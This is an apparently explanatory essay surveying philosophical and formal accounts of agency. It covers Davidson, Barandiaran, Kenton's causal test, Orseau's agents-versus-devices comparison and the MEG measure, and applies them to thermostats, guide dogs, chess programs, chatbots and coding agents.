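According to the standard theory of action, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whether something is an agent depends largely on what happens inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains the theory in two steps. First, an action is something a person does intentionally under some description. If you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know was there, alerting him is still your action, because you turned on the light intentionally. Second, you turned on the light intentionally because your desires and beliefs, such as wanting to see and believing that the switch would help, caused your hand to move in the right way.

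This account requires more than Dennett's, since the beliefs and desires have to exist and cause the agent's behavior, whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention them. They also have to work together in reasoning, with the desire supplying a goal and the belief a means to it.

The definition includes the words "in the right way" because of a problem that Davidson himself raised. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he didn't do it on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as the most serious problem for the theory. The definition is incomplete until someone can say what the right way is without relying on the idea of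 acting on purpose.

The guide dog counts as an agent on this theory if dogs have beliefs and desires, as most people assume. Davidson thought they did not, because he held that having beliefs requires language. Others reply that we are justified in crediting animals with beliefs when this best explains what they do. Even if Davidson was right, a defender can treat the theory as an account of one important kind of agency and allow for simpler kinds. According to Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), however, philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of the simpler kinds.

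Whether a machine counts as an agent depends on how demanding a definition of "belief" one uses. For List, a belief is anything in a system that represents how the world is, and a desire is anything that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. By these definitions the chess program has simple versions of both, since it stores the position on the board and scores the positions it could reach. So does the route planner, which has a map and a preference for quick routes. On a generous interpretation, even the thermostat's temperature reading and set point might count as a belief and a desire. But the thermostat hardly reasons from them, since it only checks which of two numbers is larger.

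Language models are the disputed case. Critics say they only produce text that fits the statistics of their training data. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce internal states that work as beliefs even though nobody designed them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported some evidence of this in 2023, when they found individual units in language models that track where places are and when events happened. This supports the belief half of the theory better than the desire half, because representing the world does not by itself give a system goals.

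### Goals of its own

The standard theory doesn't ask where a desire came from. Some philosophers of biology think that the origin of goals is what matters most, and that beliefs are the wrong place to start. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to be doing something, although it presumably believes nothing. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions that a system must meet together:

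- Individuality. The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up one "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
- Normativity. It regulates this activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet cannot fail to obey gravity.

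They use a small piece of mathematics to make asymmetry precise. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

- dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E): the system changes depending on itself and its environment.
- dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E): the environment does too.
- Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), with p in Q: for some stretch of time T, the system alters some of the conditions.

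The first two equations are symmetrical and could describe almost any pair of interacting things. The asymmetry comes from the equation for Δp. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, moved mostly by gravity. But the diver's muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, which makes the dive an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues then show that each condition rules something out. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but follow no norm of hers. A kitten gets what it needs when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. The bacterium meets all three conditions because it makes itself, drives its own movement, and moves in ways that keep it alive.

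The guide dog meets these conditions easily. The thermostat fails because a factory made it, a householder chose its set point, and nothing about it depends on whether the room gets warm. The chess program and the route planner fail for similar reasons. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not agents either, because a model does not produce or maintain itself and its goals come from a training procedure that people designed. They find that a model partly meets the asymmetry condition when engineers run it in a loop, because its output then shapes what it does next.

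One argument that chatbots lack norms is that they don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That is no longer true of coding agents, which read error messages and revise their work unasked. This doesn't refute the conclusion, since people still set the standard by which the code counts as wrong.

The account also doesn't require an agent to be alive. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention life, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that agents without a metabolism might be possible. Under this definition a machine could be an agent, but it would have to sustain itself through what it does, and such a machine would be difficult to build.

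The account is most vulnerable in its requirement that agents maintain themselves. A woman who gives her life for a stranger acts against her own survival, yet this is as clear a case of action as any. Defenders can reply that people also maintain habits and an identity, and that she acts to remain the person she is. But if maintaining a pattern of behaviour is enough, a trained network that keeps returning to the same goals begins to look like a candidate for agency. Defenders then need to add that an agent must be worse off when it fails, and a coding agent is apparently no worse off when its code doesn't run. This may be an important difference between dogs and programs, but it isn't clear why it should determine which of them *acts*.

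### Answering for reasons

A moral agent is someone it makes sense to praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that the person had some control over what happened, could consider the likely consequences, and was free to choose. The computer ethicist James Moor described a "full" ethical agent as one that can make ethical judgments and justify them.

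A moral agent must be able to evaluate its goals as well as have them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this ability separates persons from other agents. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Daniel Dennett similarly argued that to be morally responsible, a computer would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, as HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has.

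None of the seven items clearly qualifies. A trainer can correct a guide dog that leads someone off course, but asking the dog to justify itself would make no sense. Chatbots and coding agents can produce justifications on request, often good ones, but it is unclear whether this makes them answerable for what they did. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies", because they may behave like moral agents without feeling anything.

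This definition is far too strong for agency in general, because a two-year-old who hides the car keys has done something. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders dispute it even as a definition of *moral* agency. They separate accountability from responsibility. A rescue dog can be the source of a good deed, and we can train it to do better, but we don't hold it responsible. They think we can treat some software the same way, by modifying or deleting it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and use the software.

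### The verdicts together

| | Senses and acts | Intentional stance is useful | Acts from beliefs and desires | Sustains itself by its own norms | Answers for its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | No |
| Guide dog | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Davidson disagreed | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | In miniature, on List's definitions | No | No |
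| Route planner | Yes | Yes, narrowly | In miniature, on List's definitions | No | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Often | Disputed | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No, or not clearly |

The accounts get stricter from left to right, except for the one that requires an agent to sustain itself and the one that requires beliefs and desires, neither of which is stricter than the other. The bacterium sustains itself by its own norms but has no beliefs, and a machine could conceivably have beliefs and desires without sustaining itself.

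In the plain sense of the word, an agent is a system that would change its actions if it learned that their effects had changed. A thermostat senses and acts, but it doesn't meet this definition. If an electrician mistakenly wires it to the air conditioning instead of the heating, it will keep cooling the room all through a cold night, because nothing in it registers what its switch does. By contrast, a chess program rejects a move when it calculates that the move loses a rook. Zachary Kenton and colleagues have turned this idea into a formal causal definition, while Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes.

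### Autonomy, intelligence and consciousness

People often run agency together with three other things, and each can occur without it.

Engineers call a system autonomous when it needs little from people while it works. A thermostat is highly autonomous in this sense, yet it is barely an agent except on the weakest account of agency. A coding agent that has to ask permission before every command has very little autonomy, but it still selects the commands it asks about. Moral philosophers use "autonomy" for acting on one's own authentic motives, and Barandiaran and colleagues use it for a system that sustains itself. Even engineers may need more than one sense of the word. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and quotes one that separates technical from decisional autonomy. A route planner that recalculates by itself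 after a wrong turn has technical autonomy, but the driver still decides where to go.

Intelligence is harder to distinguish from agency, and Abel and colleagues think the relationship is not yet well understood. The bacterium has agency with hardly any intelligence, if one accepts the account that makes it an agent. A system that could answer any question in chemistry but had no preference about what happens next would be an example of the reverse. Writers have described present chatbots in both ways. Floridi says that systems like ChatGPT show "agency without intelligence", while Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", with impressive abilities but no agency of its own. Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can act without outside direction, but Barandiaran and Almendros do not think that is enough.

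A patient who wakes during surgery while a drug keeps her muscles paralysed is conscious but cannot act. A chess program chooses moves in order to win and, as far as anyone can tell, experiences nothing. So a person can doubt that computers will ever feel anything and still expect some of them to be agents. Consciousness matters more for moral agency, which Véliz and others say requires feeling.

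### Whether the word is still useful

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that "agent" has so many definitions that researchers no longer know what they are telling each other. Bent describes two papers at the same AI conference that both centred on "agents". One was about several language models making medical decisions together, and the other was about programs that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Tests of "AI agents" have the same problem, because each emphasises whatever its makers meant by the term. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

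Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- Effect on the environment. The system's actions change its surroundings in a lasting way that others can observe or measure. Bent excludes basic chatbots here.
- Goal-directed behaviour. The system pursues objectives through planning in several steps and adapts to circumstances. The objectives may come from outside.
- Awareness of state. The system keeps and updates some record of its environment, which lasts between interactions and influences what it does. A model that treats every input afresh fails.

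Systems that qualify as agents can have more or less of what Bent calls "agenticness", measured by how well they interact with their environment, learn, work independently, handle complex goals and stay coherent over time.

The coding agent meets all three requirements, provided it keeps its notes from one session to the next. It leaves changed files behind, plans and revises, and works from a record of the project. The thermostat fails the planning requirement, and the route planner probably fails the first, since it only displays a route. The proposal therefore draws the line roughly where engineers now want it. It works less well as a general account, because requiring memory to last between interactions would exclude a robot that planned brilliantly for a day and then forgot everything. Bent also distinguishes "agenticness" from agency in the philosophical sense, so meeting the requirements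 does not make a system an agent in that sense.

### What people still disagree about

Much of the disagreement over whether present AI systems are agents comes from people using different accounts of agency. Margaryan's standard is close to moral agency, while van Biezen requires only that a system make decisions unsupervised, so they could disagree about whether the same coding agent qualifies and both be right by their own standards.

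Writers who use the same source can also reach different conclusions. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) builds on the 2009 conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and finds that systems based on large models show the highest level of agency so far, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models are not agents at all. They disagree because they state the conditions differently. For Wissuchek and Zschech, normativity means that goals guide the system's behaviour, and they accept that people mostly supply the goals. The 2009 conditions required the norms to come from the system itself.

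Some disagreements about agency are about facts rather than definitions. Two people who both accept the standard theory can still differ over whether a language model has stable internal states that work as beliefs and desires. Research on the models can make progress on that question.

It is less clear what evidence could settle whether a system can make someone else's goal its own. A guide dog learned from its trainers to stop at kerbs, and few people would doubt that it is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from outside, as social norms do, provided that the individual takes them on and that success or failure has some effect on it. A coding agent has taken on goals in the sense that they steer everything it does, but it seems to have nothing at stake. Two people could agree about every line of code it will write and still disagree about whether it is an agent,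 if one thinks an agent must have something at stake and the other thinks being steered by goals is enough.

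## Formal tests for agency

Perhaps no experiment could show whether a coding agent has anything at stake, but one could test whether it fits the plain definition of an agent, a system that would act differently if it registered that its actions had different effects. An experimenter can change the effects, give the system a chance to find out, and watch what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) states this idea mathematically. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, if its actions had different effects.

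A firm meets this definition because it sets its price to make a profit and would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it. The rock reduces the flow as well as a valve would, but it would not grow if somebody fitted a wider pipe.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues describe a situation by its variables, which can take different values, and its mechanisms, which are the rules that determine how each variable depends on the others. An intervention is a change an experimenter makes to a variable or mechanism from outside, to see what else changes.

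Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. It can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanisms are its policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese lies. The mouse can get the cheese either by going where it meant to go or by slipping, so its chances are:

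- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

In the original set-up, a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. Going left now gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese and going right a 0.30 chance, the reverse of before, so the mouse switches to the left. She could instead leave the cheese where it was and make the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left would also give it a 0.70 chance then, because it would usually slide to the right, where the cheese probably is. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would get just as much cheese as the real one in the original set-up, but it would not switch after either change.

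The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, such as repeated rounds on the ice that let it learn from earlier ones. If the experimenter changes the odds for all the rounds, she has intervened on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. If she moves the cheese just once, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse cannot know, so its going to the right is no evidence that it isn't an agent.

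The method can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse may respond to changes in the ice because it cares where it ends up, or only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To find out which, the experimenter can hand out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

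Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. These include that the agents always choose the best option open to them, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. Nobody could do all this to a real company. Tom Everitt, a co-author, accepted this in the comments on an online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*. To him, it mattered more that someone could run the experiment in principle, which gives arguments about agents a definite subject, than that the work offered an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment.

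The method has already shown how a safeguard proposed for recommender systems could fail. A recommender system rewarded for clicks might nudge people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. But companies usually build such models from past data about users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which is the sign of agency under the causal definition.

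When two agents, such as a person and a robot, have exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. Still, the result fits the narrow idea of a tool as an extension of its user rather well. If a robot wanted exactly what its user wanted, it would be hard to tell the two apart by how the pair adapted.

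### Thermostats, frozen policies and language models

The finished thermostat is not an agent by this definition, as the wiring mistake with the air conditioning showed. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that its switch would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent.

By the same reasoning, a hammer and the people who design hammers together form an agent too, since the designers would change the hammer if nails changed. This is unsurprising because the larger system includes people, but it does give a precise meaning to "derived goal", a goal that a thing has only because its maker or user gave it. The thermostat works towards 19 degrees, but a person would have to notice if that target stopped making sense.

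Suppose engineers train a program on the mouse's task by rewarding it for each piece of cheese, then freeze it so it stops learning. If someone then moves the cheese to the left, the program still goes right. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy like this is generally not an agent, but that the training process is, because training with the cheese on the left would have produced a program that goes left. Training adapts the program automatically, although people set it up and chose the reward. The program and its training process can therefore adapt without anyone understanding what has changed, unlike the thermostat and its designers.

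A reader of the online summary asked whether a spinal reflex or an ant's decision to fight counts as a policy. A co-author replied that our reflexes would be different if we had evolved in a different world, so they inherit their agency from evolution much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author wanted to reserve the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably don't.

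Language models are harder to classify because a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, yet the model adapts to what it reads. Suppose a coding agent tidies projects with a command that removes temporary files, and someone has changed the command so that it deletes everything. If the agent reads a note about the change, it will probably stop using the command, even though nobody has retrained it.

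Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. It could be the fixed function from everything the model has read to what it writes next. That function hasn't changed and has only received a new input, so on this description the model resembles the frozen program that goes right. But the policy could also be the rule the model follows for the rest of the session, given what it has read so far, and that rule has changed.

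If describing a language model as a fixed function disqualifies it as an agent, people may not be agents either. If a person's brain works by fixed laws, a fixed function also maps everything she has ever experienced to what she does next, and hearing that a bridge has closed is one more input to that function. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents, and they note that we can easily tell a person that the consequences of her actions have changed. Being able to tell a language model the same thing would be an odd reason to deny that it is an agent.

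*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow a scale from Dennett that runs from adapting by evolution, through experience and planning, to learning from others. They think language models probably belong at the top because they can learn from a prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. A coding agent can adapt within a session to any information in a note or an error message, whereas a thermostat responds only to temperature.

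One note about one command is weak evidence, however. The agent might avoid the command because notes about deletion usually come with warnings. A better experiment would also change the goal, by asking the agent to wipe the project clean. If the agent then picks the command it had been avoiding, its choice depends on both the command's effect and the goal, which is hard to explain as a reaction to an alarming word.

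Other recent definitions also allow a system with frozen weights to be an agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent by its competence at goals it is given. The required competence is set by two numbers, one for how far the system may fall short of the best possible policy and one for the maximum depth, or complexity, of the goals. A fixed policy can qualify if it takes the goal as an input. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) counts a system as an agent if it keeps track of context across conversations, pursues its user's objectives through actions it chooses as it goes, and adjusts to feedback.

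### Agents and devices

The causal test requires an experimenter who can change how the world works, but often we only have a record of what a system did. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask what we can learn from such a record.

They compare two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A "device" explanation says which output follows which input, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever best achieves it, apart from occasional mistakes. The two explanations start level, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the system is an agent:

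P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed moves if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. M<sub>d</sub> is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices were the more than 100 trillion rules that choose the next move from the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. The table gives −ln M for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

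| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

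For the magenta balloon the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e<sup>6.85</sup> is about 944, the agent explanation is 944 times as likely as the device explanation, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 0.999. The trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent can be clumsy. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a triangle following a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have got there.

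In the wall-following case, a one-line rule predicts the triangle's path much better than any of the four goals does. This shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. The comparison does not test whether the triangle wants to avoid walls, because "avoid walls" was not among the four goals.

The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, is at the other extreme. This network chooses strong moves even without searching ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. Orseau and colleagues' test therefore strongly favors describing it as an agent. Yet the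 network is a frozen policy, and if someone reversed the rules so that the loser won, it would presumably keep playing to win the old game. Kenton and colleagues would generally not call such a policy an agent.

The two tests give different results because they use different evidence. The compression test measures how briefly we can describe a system's behaviour by naming a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this test uses only what the system actually does, so it may mistake something accidentally optimal, such as the rock that blocks the pipe, for an agent. The test would probably classify the rock correctly, though, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device description. The objection works much better against the clockwork mouse. As long as the cheese is nearly always on the right, the clockwork mouse and the real one produce identical records, and no calculation on those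 records can separate them. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the compression test has little to work with when a system makes only one simple choice, because "left" or "right" is already about as short as a description can be.

But a record may be all we have, and we can seldom change the rules of a market or a war to see who adapts. In such cases, the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is a reasonable guide, as long as nobody takes it to show what the system would do in other circumstances.

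### Measuring goal-directedness

Both methods set out to sort things into agents and others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, follows Dennett in asking how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does:

MEG = max<sub>m</sub> E[Σ (log m(D | S) − log 1/n)]

D is a decision, S is what the system observes when making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each m is a model of how something with the supposed goal might behave. It reaches a particular level of success and is otherwise as random as possible ("maximum entropy"), so its only assumptions about the system are the goal and how good the system is at reaching it. The formula compares the most predictive m with random guessing.

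Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and that goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms:

- The model's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- A coin flip scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, because repeated success is less likely to be an accident. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

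MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a program crossing a small grid beside a cliff in a gusty wind. As they made the program act at random more often, its score fell towards 0. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, although the program was still acting optimally. More ways of behaving would now reach the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. When they used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed above 30, because the program always went to the nearest part of the target, as if it had a narrower goal.

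A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "it wants to avoid cheese" predicts its behaviour perfectly. This seems right for a mouse, but the measure gives an odd result for the miswired thermostat, which makes a cold room colder every time. It would score as highly for keeping the room away from the set temperature as a properly wired thermostat does for keeping the room close to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score. That would show which way the thermostat is pushing the temperature, but not that the thermostat is unable to notice this.

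A larger problem is that the score depends on the situations used to measure it. The clockwork mouse scores the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if the cheese is on either side equally often. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead into different situations. They suggest that combining their measure with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behavior.

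The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how far a language model aims to produce its own text would not be very informative. A system that aims at something nobody measured may get a misleadingly low score. They recommend reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score means only that the researcher found little evidence.

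### How the observer's choices enter

All three methods give an answer only after somebody decides what to include. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They split agency into four parts, building on conditions set out by Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that each part depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices about what to count.

The observer must draw a boundary around the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A boundary around a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and that choice can change which policy is best for the program.

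The system must also be the source of what it does. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as the wall's action, but it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator. On a causal account like that of Kenton and colleagues, what counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes.

A formal test for agency also needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and we could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A more serious problem is that a goal under which every outcome is equally good is consistent with any behaviour.

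Finally, the system must adapt. A program that always gives the same output for the same input meets this requirement if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule that produces the output must change. The same problem arose with the coding agent that read a note about a dangerous command.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of this. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) says that their method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In one of their examples, a learning system has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that advises it. These are two agents with different goals in a detailed model, but the system contains only one agent in a coarser model. They consider both models accurate.

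The causal definition has a more serious dependence on the modeller, who must label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without those labels, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version. Since the mouse and the question about it are the same in both, this looks like a defect in the definition rather than a discovery about agency. MEG gives the same result for both versions.

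Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with puzzles for MEG. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese is no different from one wandering about, because every path is equally good. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases do little to weaken MEG, because it gives 0 when nothing the mouse does could affect the supposed goal, and 0 is a sensible score when there is no evidence either way.

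Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Further experiments can rule out some of these. If the mouse ignores yellow wax, for example, it didn't just want something yellow. But one can always divide the remaining goal more finely, and no finite set of experiments will single out one description. They are right about this, though it's equally true of people. We may never settle whether a man at a bar wants a beer, that brand of beer or some company, but he certainly came in for a reason. Similarly, a system may have some goal within a range of candidates even if we can't tell exactly which one.

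Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that researchers cannot avoid the difficulty by looking inside a system, since different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then had two kinds of classifier guess, from a network's weights alone, which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion because, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the fault may lie with the classifiers.

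The formulas are harder to apply in real settings because other agents are usually present. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects its rival to do. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits how far the formulas can be applied, but the mice may still have goals.

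Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what the goals are.

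### Whether the question becomes arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. If that meant any frame was as good as any other, the dispute about tools and agents would be empty, because anyone could choose a frame in which a laptop was an agent or one in which it wasn't.

Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet nobody considers it a matter of opinion. A passenger walking towards the front of a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 125 relative to the track. Once we specify the frame, a measurement can prove a claim about the passenger's speed wrong. Likewise, the experimenter chooses the variables, but whether the mouse switches sides when she moves the cheese doesn't depend on her choice. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which presents a theory of biological agency, similarly asks researchers to state the timescale they are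 considering, so that claims about agency become "falsifiable".

The comparison with motion is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically. Two people using different frames can therefore find it hard to tell how far they disagree.

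Another response is to look for a definition that depends less on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that under existing approaches, the interpretation of agency can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It proposes to explain how a system itself initiates an action, and distinguishes systems that only pursue goals from those that switch between goals or generate new ones. Even if this works, someone still has to decide what counts as part of the system, so the definition would still depend partly on the observer.

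The reason for asking usually narrows the choice of frame. A householder who wants to know whether her thermostat will detect a wiring mistake should draw the boundary around the box on the wall, because no designer will come to rebuild it. An official who wants to know how a company's recommender will respond to a new law should include the training process, because the company will retrain the system and the training will adapt to the law. Giving a rock the goal of convincing us that it is a rock is a bad choice for almost any purpose, because it predicts nothing we didn't already expect. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for choosing frames, but leave the choice of principle open.

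Frame-dependence also applies to people. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. If a machine's agency is unreal because it depends on the observer's frame, then so is Mr Jones's.

Being a tool is also relative, but to a user and a use. Whether the coding agent is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, over what period we watch it and which changes count as adapting. A person who claims that computers can *only* be tools must therefore show that the machine is not an agent in every frame that suits the purpose. One frame is not enough, because there is a frame in which even Mr Jones is not an agent. A person who claims that the machine is an agent has less to prove, but must name the frame, and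 it can't be one in which rocks are agents too.

How much adaptation we find in a coding agent that works through the night depends on where we draw the system's boundary. There is hardly any in the model as it produces a single word, and a great deal, much of it done by people, in the company that retrains the model every few months. The computer's owner wants to know what the agent will do before morning if one of its commands has an unexpected effect. For her, the system is the model with its software and notes over one night, and she can test it by changing what a command does on a spare machine and leaving the agent to work.

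## Capabilities that would mark the change from tool to agent

When people say that a machine is no longer just a tool, they usually point to something it did, such as acting before anyone had approved, working all night, or starting a job nobody had asked for. These are easier to notice than how a coding agent responds to a sabotaged command, which few owners will test, even on a spare machine. Six such easily noticed capabilities come up repeatedly. Each could be a sign that the machine is an agent, or only that it has more autonomy. One test is to look for a simple device that has the capability and plainly isn't an agent. If one exists, the capability cannot mark the change by itself.

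### Acting without approval of each step

A system acts without approval when its commands take effect before anyone has agreed to them. Feng and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request, and may suggest actions but waits for agreement. |
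| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off, but has no other control. |

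They apply every level to one request, with the same model, software and computer each time. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 she looks for reports herself while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 she edits the agent's draft plan and does the data analysis herself. At level 3 the agent asks her which parts of the literature to explore further. At level 4 it picks the datasets and consults her only to get a password or confirm the report's format. At level 5 she receives the finished report.

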